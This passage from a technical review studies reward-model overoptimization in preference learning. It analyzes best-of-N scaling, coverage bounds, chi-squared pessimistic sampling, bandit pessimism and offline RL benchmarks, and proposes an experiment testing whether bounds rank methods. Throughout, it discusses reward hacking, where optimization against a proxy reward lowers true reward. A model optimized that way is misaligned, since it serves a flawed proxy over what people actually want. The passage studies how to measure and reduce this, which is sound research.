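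The $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ forms fit almost equally well because the data cover a narrow range of $\log M$. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range $\sqrt{\log M}$ is nearly linear in $\log M$. If ten datasets spaced as in the main experiment followed a $\sqrt{\log M}$ law exactly, the $\log M$ fit would still have an $R^2$ of 0.998. The gap of 0.002 in the first row is therefore about the largest this design could produce without noise.

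Some features of the design limit what the fit says about the model:

- Every dataset has 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. The law may describe the value of more prompts and not of more comparisons on the same prompts.
- The test prompts are new, so none of the tested responses appears in the comparisons. Taken literally, the proof would then allow no gain at all. The proxy's ability to generalize has to supply the whole gain, and the model represents that ability only by the number $p$, which Aouad and colleagues don't estimate.
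- The search stops at $N = 8{,}192$, or 8 nats. In the model, the data are the tighter limit at 300,000 comparisons only if $p$ is below about 0.005. Otherwise the measured peak could be too low.
- Gold scores were not quite normal. On four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the skewness ranged from −0.75 to −0.22.

The height of the peak also doesn't determine the shape of the curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities as selection gets stronger: true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N, the peak is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so a law for the peak determines only that combination of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The peak could therefore change smoothly with the amount of data even if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not.

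### What a coverage bound predicts

Coverage bounds also predict growth like $\sqrt{\log M}$, without Aouad and colleagues' model of how prompts and responses overlap. Suppose a learner has a single-policy guarantee, and let the comparator be the policy that draws $N$ responses and picks the best by true reward. In units of $\sigma$, the comparator gains about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ if rewards are normal, which is slightly too generous. Its coverage coefficient is about $N/2$. Leaving out constants, the guarantee then certifies a gain over the reference policy of at least

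$$G(N) = \sqrt{2\log N} - \sqrt{\frac{N\log|\Pi|}{2M}}.$$

The same expression describes best-of-N run on a proxy whose mean squared error is $\log|\Pi|/M$. The gain increases slowly with $N$ while the possible error increases quickly, so $G$ has a peak. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$N\log N = \frac{4M}{\log|\Pi|}, \qquad G = \sqrt{2\log N} - \sqrt{\frac{2}{\log N}}.$$

The best $N$ therefore grows almost in proportion to $M/\log|\Pi|$, and the certified gain grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$. The table uses $\log|\Pi| = 10$, which corresponds to a tiny class of about 22,000 policies.

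| Comparisons $M$ | Best $N$ | Certified gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 59 | 2.16 |
| 6,000 | 400 | 2.88 |
| 60,000 | 3,000 | 3.50 |
| 300,000 | 12,700 | 3.89 |

A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits the last column with an $R^2$ above 0.999. Against a fixed comparator, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$, so the gain levels off along a curve of the form $a - b/\sqrt M$. If the $\sqrt{\log M}$ law were exact, that curve would fit the ten datasets with an $R^2$ of only about 0.89. The bound therefore fits the measurements only if it competes with better policies as $M$ grows.

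This agreement doesn't favor any one regularizer. Most of the χPO runs seem to have used the weaker penalty, for which the rate derived earlier is $M^{-1/5}$. If the error shrank only at that rate, the best $N$ would grow like $M^{2/5}$, and the certified gain would still grow like $\sqrt{\log M}$, with a smaller slope. On a normally distributed proxy, the reverse KL penalty shifts the average score by $d$ and has a coverage coefficient of $e^{d^2}$. The certified gain is then $d - e^{d^2/2}\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/M}$, whose peak also grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$. In general, the law appears whenever the possible error is a power of the coverage times a negative power of the amount of data. The methods would differ only in the slope and intercept, and because both are fitted, the law can't distinguish the methods.

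The bound also gives the wrong $N$ for the peak gain in real networks. The gain it guarantees is positive only if $M$ exceeds about $0.68\log|\Pi|$. With the number of parameters standing in for $\log|\Pi|$, as in the earlier calculation for χPO, a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy would need about 410 million comparisons before the bound guaranteed any gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the bound is highest at $N = 1$, which is the reference policy. Yet the measured peak gain rose steadily with $M$, and the gain at $N = 1$ is zero by definition, so selection did help.

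Measuring the proxy's error directly, instead of using $\log|\Pi|$, would give a better prediction. If the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is $\varepsilon$ standard deviations, the peak falls where $N\log N = 4/\varepsilon^2$, so $N \approx 8$ for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $N \approx 89$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An experimenter with a gold model can measure $\varepsilon$ on held-out prompts and check whether the peak occurs at the predicted $N$.

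### Best-of-N against a bound in the proxy's error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze best-of-N in this way. They take a reward model with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference policy's responses to one prompt, and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. For any comparator, best-of-N falls short by at most about

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C(\pi_{\text{cp}})\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

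As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's. The second term grows because, with more draws, the reward model is more likely to overrate a worse response enough for it to be selected.

They also prove that every method using the same reward model falls short of the comparator $\pi_{\text{cp}}$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{cp}})\,\varepsilon^2}$ in the worst case. Best-of-N can't always reach that limit, even with the best $N$. For example, with $R_{\max} = 1$, $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best $N$ is about 137. Each term in best-of-N's bound is then about 0.12, while $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is 0.04. Making the reward model ten times as accurate cuts the limit tenfold but cuts best-of-N's shortfall only by a factor of 4.6. The proof of this gap uses comparators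 whose average probability ratio is small but whose largest ratio is very large. When the largest ratio is also small, best-of-N matches the limit up to a logarithm.

The data-size law doesn't show this difference either. Both rates depend on the product $C\varepsilon^2$, so if $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks like $1/M$, both give a certified gain that grows like $\sqrt{2\log M}$.

A bound can also use the reward model's largest error instead of its average error. If no score is off by more than $e$, the highest-scoring of $N$ draws has a true reward at most $2e$ below the best of those draws, whatever $N$ is. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a bound for best-of-N that grows with this largest error. For a neural reward model, nobody knows the largest error over all possible responses.

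### Sampling with a χ² penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, leaves the policy's weights alone and samples from the exact solution for a χ² penalty:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The number $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws $N$ responses, finds the $\lambda$ that makes their average weight 1, and accepts responses one at a time with probability proportional to their weight. Suppose four responses score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and $\beta = 0.2$. Then $\lambda$ is 0.35, and the weights are 0, 0, 0.75 and 3.25. Sampling by weight returns the top response 81% of the time and the next one 19% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, sampling always returns the top response, as best-of-4 does.

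This separates caution from computation. In best-of-N, a larger $N$ means both more draws and harder selection. In pessimistic sampling, $\beta$ sets how hard to select, and a larger $N$ only brings the samples closer to the target distribution. Once $N$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most about

$$\sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{cp}})\,\varepsilon^2} + \beta\,C(\pi_{\text{cp}}) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

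however much larger $N$ becomes. With the best $\beta$, this matches the limit up to a constant, but the best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and the comparator's coverage, which a developer doesn't know. The χ² penalty also makes the sampling affordable. The number of draws grows like $R_{\max}/\beta$, while accepting and rejecting responses under a reverse KL penalty takes a number that grows like $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$.

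Huang, Block and colleagues tested the algorithm on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and college math and chemistry questions, using four reference policies and four reward models. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They did not test one of the policies on MATH, which leaves 44 settings, 11 for each reward model. The table lists the reward models from smallest to largest, with the number of settings in which each method had the higher average accuracy and the change in accuracy relative to the reference policy for Mistral-7B on GSM8K.

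| Reward model | Pessimistic sampling higher | Best-of-8,192 higher | Mistral-7B, pessimistic sampling (%) | Mistral-7B, best-of-8,192 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 10 (and one tie) | 0 | +4.2 ± 1.8 | −12.1 ± 2.0 |
| Gemma-based | 10 | 1 | +25.4 ± 1.9 | +22.5 ± 2.1 |
| Llama-based | 4 | 7 | +57.3 ± 1.8 | +58.3 ± 1.9 |
| ArmoRM | 4 | 7 | +53.2 ± 1.8 | +63.7 ± 1.8 |

Pessimistic sampling helps with the two weaker reward models, where heavy selection can leave accuracy below the reference policy's. With the two stronger ones, best-of-8,192 does better more often than not. Most of these differences are within the noise, but pessimistic sampling is clearly worse for Mistral-7B with ArmoRM. On one GSM8K problem that Huang, Block and colleagues examined, ArmoRM scored a correct answer above every incorrect one. In that case, picking the highest-scoring answer gives a correct one whatever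 the average reward error, and pessimism can only reduce accuracy. Since pessimistic sampling approaches best-of-N as $\beta$ shrinks, its worse result also suggests that the search over $\beta$ didn't include small enough values.

The comparison favors pessimism because Huang, Block and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for their method in each setting but fixed $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-N. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ performs about as well as their method. The experiments support the smaller claim that accuracy stays nearly level as $N$ grows when $\beta$ is suitable, though the researchers found that avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required tuning $\beta$.

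Their theory can explain the near-tie. When rewards are 0 or 1, a natural comparator is the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. If the reference policy answers correctly a quarter of the time, this restriction makes every correct answer four times as likely, so the average and largest probability ratios are both 4. Best-of-N is already close to optimal in this case. The result therefore agrees with the theory but doesn't test the gap it predicts, which would require graded rewards, such as the quality of a whole proof. A trial on AlpacaEval 2 had graded comparisons, but with 128 questions and five repetitions it was too noisy to separate the methods.

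Soft best-of-$N$ is another way to soften selection. It picks among the $N$ responses at random, with a preference for high scores. Aminian and colleagues found that it reduced overoptimization when the reward model was weak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) combines the reward model's score with a separate pessimism term and compares this method with the χ² sampler, soft best-of-$N$ and a version of best-of-$N$ that draws a random number of responses. It reports that its method lost less accuracy to reward hacking than the others, and that adding χ² sampling left the method's stability about the same.

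## Can a vacuous bound still rank methods?

When calculated from a parameter count, χPO's theorem bounds the shortfall on summarization at about 1,500, but the largest possible shortfall is 1. A defender of the theorem can still argue that the method with the smaller bound will usually do better in practice. Researchers have examined similar claims in bandit theory, offline reinforcement learning and research on why neural networks generalize to new data.

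A vacuous bound sometimes ranks methods correctly. Jiang and Xie discuss importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's reward by giving more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy makes likelier. Suppose each episode has 20 decisions between two actions, the recorded policy chose at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. On average, only one recorded episode in 1,048,576 matches the new policy, and the bound contains the square root of that number. With 10,000 episodes, there is a 99% chance that none matches, which makes the estimate zero. Yet the data contain about 100,000 examples of each action, so averaging each action's rewards would work well. The bound for importance sampling is vacuous here, but it correctly ranks the method below averaging because the factor that grows exponentially with episode length reflects a real failure. In preference learning,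 nobody knows in advance which factors in a bound reflect real failures.

### Three bandit rules with the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared pessimism with its alternatives in the bandit problem. Arm $i$ has $n_i$ recorded pulls with average payoff $\hat\mu_i$, and the learner picks the arm with the highest value of

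$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic, and $\alpha = 0$ makes it greedy. Learners that can keep experimenting usually use optimism, but here the learner chooses only once.

Xiao and colleagues proved that for $k$ arms and any $\alpha$ between $-\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ and $\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$, the worst-case shortfall is at most $12\sqrt{\log(k/\delta)/\min_i n_i}$. They also proved that every rule's worst-case shortfall is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$. Greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules are therefore all worst-case optimal, up to a logarithmic factor. They tie because the data can't show whether the least-tried arm is the best arm or a bad one. A pessimistic rule does badly if it skips that arm and the arm was the best, and an optimistic rule does badly if it picks the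 arm and the arm was bad.

This bound can't rank the three rules even when it is informative, and with 31 arms it stays above 1 until every arm has about 600 pulls. Xiao and colleagues therefore derived a separate, problem-dependent bound for each rule. In the table, the arms are ordered from best to worst, $\Delta_i$ is how far arm $i$ falls below the best, and $L = \log(k/\delta)$. The last two columns apply the formulas, with $\delta = 0.05$, to the earlier bandit with one often-pulled arm and thirty rarely pulled ones.

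| Rule | Bound, before adding $\delta$ | Bound in the example | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | $\min_i\big[\Delta_i + \sqrt{8L/n_i}\big]$ | 0.28 | 0 |
| Optimistic | $\min_i\big[\Delta_i + \max_{j>i}\sqrt{8L/n_j}\big]$ | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Greedy | $\min_i\big[\Delta_i + \sqrt{2L/n_i} + \max_{j>i}\sqrt{2L/n_j}\big]$ | 1.96 | about 0.30 |

The method with the best bound does perform best. But the greedy rule's bound is far worse than the optimistic rule's, although both rules nearly always choose a neglected arm, which needs only three payouts in four pulls to beat the good arm's average of 0.7. The gap arises because Xiao and colleagues loosened the formulas to make them readable, and this loosened the greedy formula more.

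The formulas show that pessimism works when one good arm has many pulls, while optimism works when every arm worse than some good arm has many pulls. If the data cover only the bad arms, optimism does better. If the $m$ arms with many pulls are chosen at random from the $k$ arms, the pessimistic bound is lower than the optimistic one with probability at least $1 - 1/\binom{k}{m}$, which is 50% for one arm of two and 99.6% for five arms of ten. Xiao and colleagues also simulated the actual shortfalls. With two arms, each rule was best on half of the problems, and as the number of arms grew, the share on which pessimism was best approached 1. So the bounds ranked the rules in the same order as the simulations, but only on average over many problems.

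Xiao and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there is a problem on which some other worst-case optimal algorithm does better, by a factor that grows without limit as the data increase. They then proposed a criterion that favours pessimism. It divides the shortfall on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the learner already knows which arm is best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of pulls. The greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit. The criterion resembles a single-policy guarantee because it gives less weight to failures on problems where the data hardly cover the best arm, so anyone who cares equally about all problems has no reason to accept it.

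The ranking reverses if methods are judged by their average shortfall over problems drawn from a known distribution. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest expected reward given the data, then has the lowest average shortfall. This is why DPO came out slightly ahead of χPO in the four-response problem when a coin flip broke the tie. The expected reward here takes account of what the learner knew beforehand. Suppose that prior knowledge about each arm is worth ten pulls with four payouts. An arm that then pays out four times in four pulls has an expected rate of 8/14, or 0.57, and the learner keeps the good arm without any added pessimism. Nobody can write down such a distribution of problems for rewards on text.

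### Pessimistic methods on control benchmarks

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning were testing pessimism on simulated robots and mazes well before χPO. The usual benchmark was D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour with a known reward. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), one of the best-known pessimistic methods, lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data.

In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) added one term to TD3, an ordinary online algorithm. Their method, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximizes

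$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\big],$$

where $Q$ is the learned estimate of future reward, $s$ is a recorded situation and $a$ is the action recorded there. The only other change was to rescale the inputs. TD3+BC matched the best methods of the time with less than half the running time. Fujimoto and Gu also stripped CQL and a second method, Fisher-BRC, of implementation changes that had little to do with their central ideas, such as larger networks and pretraining. Performance fell sharply on many tasks, so some of the credit for these methods' scores belongs to the implementation. On penalties, Fujimoto and Gu wrote that there is "no fundamental argument" for minimizing one divergence instead of another.

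Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) added a few recent design choices to TD3+BC in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their version, ReBRAC, uses deeper networks, layer normalization, larger batches on some tasks, a longer planning horizon on the mazes, and separate penalties for the policy and the value estimate. They tuned ReBRAC, TD3+BC and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), another common baseline, on four random seeds and scored them on ten new ones. The table shows average scores. SAC-RND is a more elaborate method that penalizes unfamiliar actions.

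| Tasks | TD3+BC, tuned | IQL, tuned | CQL | SAC-RND | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 82.6 | 81.2 |
| Mazes | 28.7 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 60.9 | 76.8 |
| Robot hand | 49.9 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 12.9 | 58.6 |

ReBRAC beat CQL on all three sets of tasks and came close to SAC-RND on locomotion. Tarasov and colleagues took CQL's scores from earlier papers and did not retune it, which weakens that comparison. Because ReBRAC also penalizes unfamiliar actions, the results don't count against caution in general, but they do count against using the theory behind a method to predict its rank. Tarasov and colleagues also note that the researchers who introduced ReBRAC's general framework had tried KL, kernel and Wasserstein distances as penalties and found no consistent advantage for any.

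Tuning can change the gap between even recent methods. The 2025 paper *Guided Flow Policy* reports new runs of ReBRAC and a method called FQL on a set of large mazes, with a longer planning horizon as the main change. ReBRAC's score rose from 81 to 95.9 and FQL's from 79 to 88.1, which widened the gap from 2 points to about 8.

The largest comparison so far is by Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with up to about 200 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm-dataset pair. ACT, an imitation method that ignores rewards, came first on continuous control. Simple cloning of the best-scoring recordings came first on Atari games. CQL finished last on continuous control and third of five on Atari. In 92% of the algorithm-dataset pairs, scores varied more across hyperparameter settings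 than across random seeds.

Omi and colleagues also measured how well rankings carry over between data sources, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across datasets recorded from humans, scripts, trained agents and other sources, τ averaged about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of datasets of the same sizes. A theorem that always puts the same method first can't match rankings that change this much. A bound that depends on coverage could, in principle, because coverage changes with the source of the data. Benchmark size also matters. Random subsets of 10 to 15 datasets had a different winner from the full set 20% to 25% of the time, and the tests of χPO, HyPO and PEPO each used only one or two training sets.

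### Good scores from wrong rewards

A pessimistic method can also score well for a reason unrelated to its reward estimates. Li, Misra and colleagues (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained several offline methods, including CQL and IQL, on standard datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, the resulting policies often did much better than the policy that produced the data and than plain imitation, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true rewards.

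Their explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. In their grid example, an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings that touch the lava stop early, and the longest ones reach the key. A pessimistic learner assigns its lowest values to situations outside the data, so it prefers paths along which the data continue, regardless of the reward labels. All three wrong rewards led to the same policy, which reached the key, while imitation failed. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic method does well if either the rewards are right or the data favour good behaviour. More varied data can make such a method more sensitive to wrong rewards, whereas a coverage bound never gets worse when the data cover more.

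Preference data can have a similar bias. If the reference policy wrote both responses, staying close to the data mostly reproduces the reference policy. But in UltraFeedback, some responses come from much stronger models, so a method that pulls the policy toward them may improve it without learning anything from the labels. Adding a fine-tuning loss to DPO pulls the policy toward them directly. Li and colleagues recommend training on both right and wrong rewards, and the equivalent for preference learning is a control run with shuffled labels.

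### Ranking networks by their generalization bounds

Theorists have also proved many bounds on the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and on its training data. Almost all of them are vacuous for modern networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, asked whether the bounds could still rank networks correctly by their gap. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout, and trained an image classifier for each of the 2,187 combinations. They then computed Kendall's τ between each measure and the actual gap.

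A high τ can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked depth perfectly but was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over groups and settings. The depth measure scores only 0.11 on this average, called Ψ.

| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
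| Bound from the VC dimension, a classical count of capacity | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Bound from the spectral norms of the layers | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The true gap plus noise (standard deviation 0.02) | 0.714 | 0.487 |

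The spectral bound ranked about three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order, partly because more dropout usually narrows the gap but increases the norms in the bound. The best measures came from the PAC-Bayes approach, which is based on how far the weights can move before the training error rises. The scaled sharpness measure even scored higher on Ψ than the noisy copy of the true gap. So some vacuous bounds ranked networks usefully while others did worse than chance, and the proofs alone didn't show which bounds would be useful.

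Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to the averaging. In their view, a theory should hold under all the conditions it claims to cover, so its worst result matters most. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 4 against a depth of 5, and trained ten networks for each setting. For each pair, they recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap, discarding pairs whose gaps differed by less than the noise.

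Across 24 measures and 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair of settings on which it was wrong every time. Most measures handled changes in the amount of training data, though some bounds grew with more data while the gap shrank. Most failed when depth changed, and the best PAC-Bayes measure worked for some changes in depth but failed completely from 4 to 5. Norm-based measures did better than the rest when the learning rate changed. For width, only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings passed the noise filter. Later, *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) found much the same pattern. PAC-Bayes flatness measures correlated best overall, but many measures failed completely on at least one pair of groups.

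Dziugaite and colleagues also show that a valid bound can depend on something irrelevant. For a simple linear classifier, one bound grows with the length of the weight vector, although multiplying every weight by ten changes no prediction. Coverage has the same weakness. If a policy learns to end every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference policy uses once in a million answers, the policy's coverage coefficient rises about a millionfold, but the quality of its answers hardly changes.

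### One formula for every policy

Jiang et al. and Dziugaite et al. could ignore unknown constants because each group applied the same formula to every network. In preference learning, each method has its own theorem, with different constants and a different measure of error, so a ranking based on the theorems' right-hand sides partly reflects differences between the proofs. A ranking test needs a quantity that means the same thing for every policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound provides one, because it limits the gap between proxy and gold reward to $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$ for any policy, regardless of how it was trained.

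Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a fixed loss, so that a network with a smaller gap also had a smaller error. The equivalent for preference learning is to compare policies with the same proxy reward, since the policy with the smaller gap then has the higher gold reward. An experimenter should train one reward model and optimize several policies against it with different penalties, so that the error $\varepsilon$ is the same for all of them and only the coverage differs.

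In this setup, by the earlier argument for reverse KL, the optimal policy under a χ² penalty has the lowest coverage coefficient of any policy with the same proxy reward. The bound therefore always ranks the χ² policy ahead of the reverse KL policy. Whether this ranking is correct depends on where the proxy makes its errors.

The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows both possibilities. With proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the reverse KL policy at $\beta = 0.5$ gives the responses probabilities of 0.78, 0.10 and 0.12, and its expected proxy reward is 1.01. The χ² policy with the same expected proxy reward gives them probabilities of 0.94, 0.03 and 0.04. In the first case below, the proxy reward is 2 too high for the rare response C, as before. In the second, it is correct for C but 0.5 too high for the common response A.

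| Where the proxy errs | Penalty | Gap the bound allows | Actual gap | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare response C | Reverse KL | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Rare response C | χ² | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Common response A | Reverse KL | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Common response A | χ² | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The bound holds in all four rows, and none of its values is vacuous. But in the second case it ranks the policies in the wrong order, because the χ² penalty keeps the policy on a common response that the proxy overrates. Many comparisons would normally correct this error, but not if the reward model is too small to represent the true reward or if the labelers share a bias.

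### A test for preference learning

The test should use a gold model that labels pairs of responses from the reference policy, with labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry probabilities so that proxy and gold rewards share a scale. Experimenters would train proxies of, say, three sizes on three amounts of data, and optimize policies against each proxy with reverse KL, χ² and a mixture of the two. At every checkpoint of every run they would record:

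- the gain in proxy reward and in gold reward over the reference policy, on prompts that neither training nor tuning used;
- the proxy's root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on fresh responses from the reference policy, after subtracting each prompt's average error;
- the KL divergence and an estimate of $\log C(\pi)$, both for whole responses;
- the average length of the responses.

The coverage coefficient is hard to estimate by sampling. If the log probability ratio follows a normal distribution and the KL divergence is 10 nats, $C(\pi)$ is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Half of that total comes from responses that together make up about four in a million of the policy's outputs. An estimate from 1,000 responses will usually be about ten times too low, which is an error of 2.3 in a logarithm of 20. Rankings by the logarithm should mostly stay the same despite this error, but experimenters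 should check them with a larger sample.

The main measure should be Kendall's τ between $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$ and the measured gap between proxy and gold reward. It should be computed separately for the penalty's form, its strength, the amount of data and the size of the proxy, each time using runs that differ only in that factor. A single τ over all runs would overstate how well the bound ranks methods, because training longer usually increases both the coverage coefficient and the gap. For comparisons of the penalty's form, τ should come from checkpoints with equal proxy reward. Each average should be reported with the worst result, which is the pair of settings on which the bound most often predicts the wrong direction. Ranking the runs by KL divergence alone shows whether the probability ratio adds anything, and ranking them by a second seed's gap shows the highest τ that noise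 allows.

Published results already allow a very small version of this test, with win rates in place of gold reward. χPO's bound gets looser as $\beta$ falls, so it predicts lower quality at $\beta = 0.005$ than at 0.05. In the summarization experiment of Huang and colleagues, this prediction was right after one epoch and wrong after four. The two-epoch difference of 3.3 points is about 1.4 standard errors, so a noise filter would exclude it. Random guessing would also be expected to get one of two predictions right, but two pairs are far too few to judge a theorem.

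Penalties should also be compared under the same tuning budget, as *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes. It treats a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter. Omi and colleagues found that 25 to 50 trials captured most of the gain from tuning on continuous control, although the ranking of algorithms took more trials to settle. Tuning three penalties on each of nine proxies with 25 trials takes 675 runs, before any repeated seeds. Tuning and scoring should use separate seeds, as in the ReBRAC experiments, and separate prompts. Experimenters should also fix the sampling temperature and check that any advantage remains among policies with similar response lengths.

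A second set of runs should use comparisons of another model's responses, because χPO's theorem no longer applies to such data and the method's advantage should shrink. Each set needs control runs with shuffled labels. If the control policies beat the reference policy on gold reward, part of every method's score comes from the responses rather than the preference labels.

The two error patterns in the three-response example suggest where the bound's ranking is likely to fail. A small proxy makes errors on common responses however much data it has, so the χ² penalty may do no better than reverse KL, or may do worse. A large proxy trained on many comparisons should be wrong mainly on rare responses, which is the case that favours χ². If the coverage argument explains overoptimization, the χ² penalty's advantage over reverse KL at equal proxy reward should therefore grow with proxy size and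 the number of comparisons.
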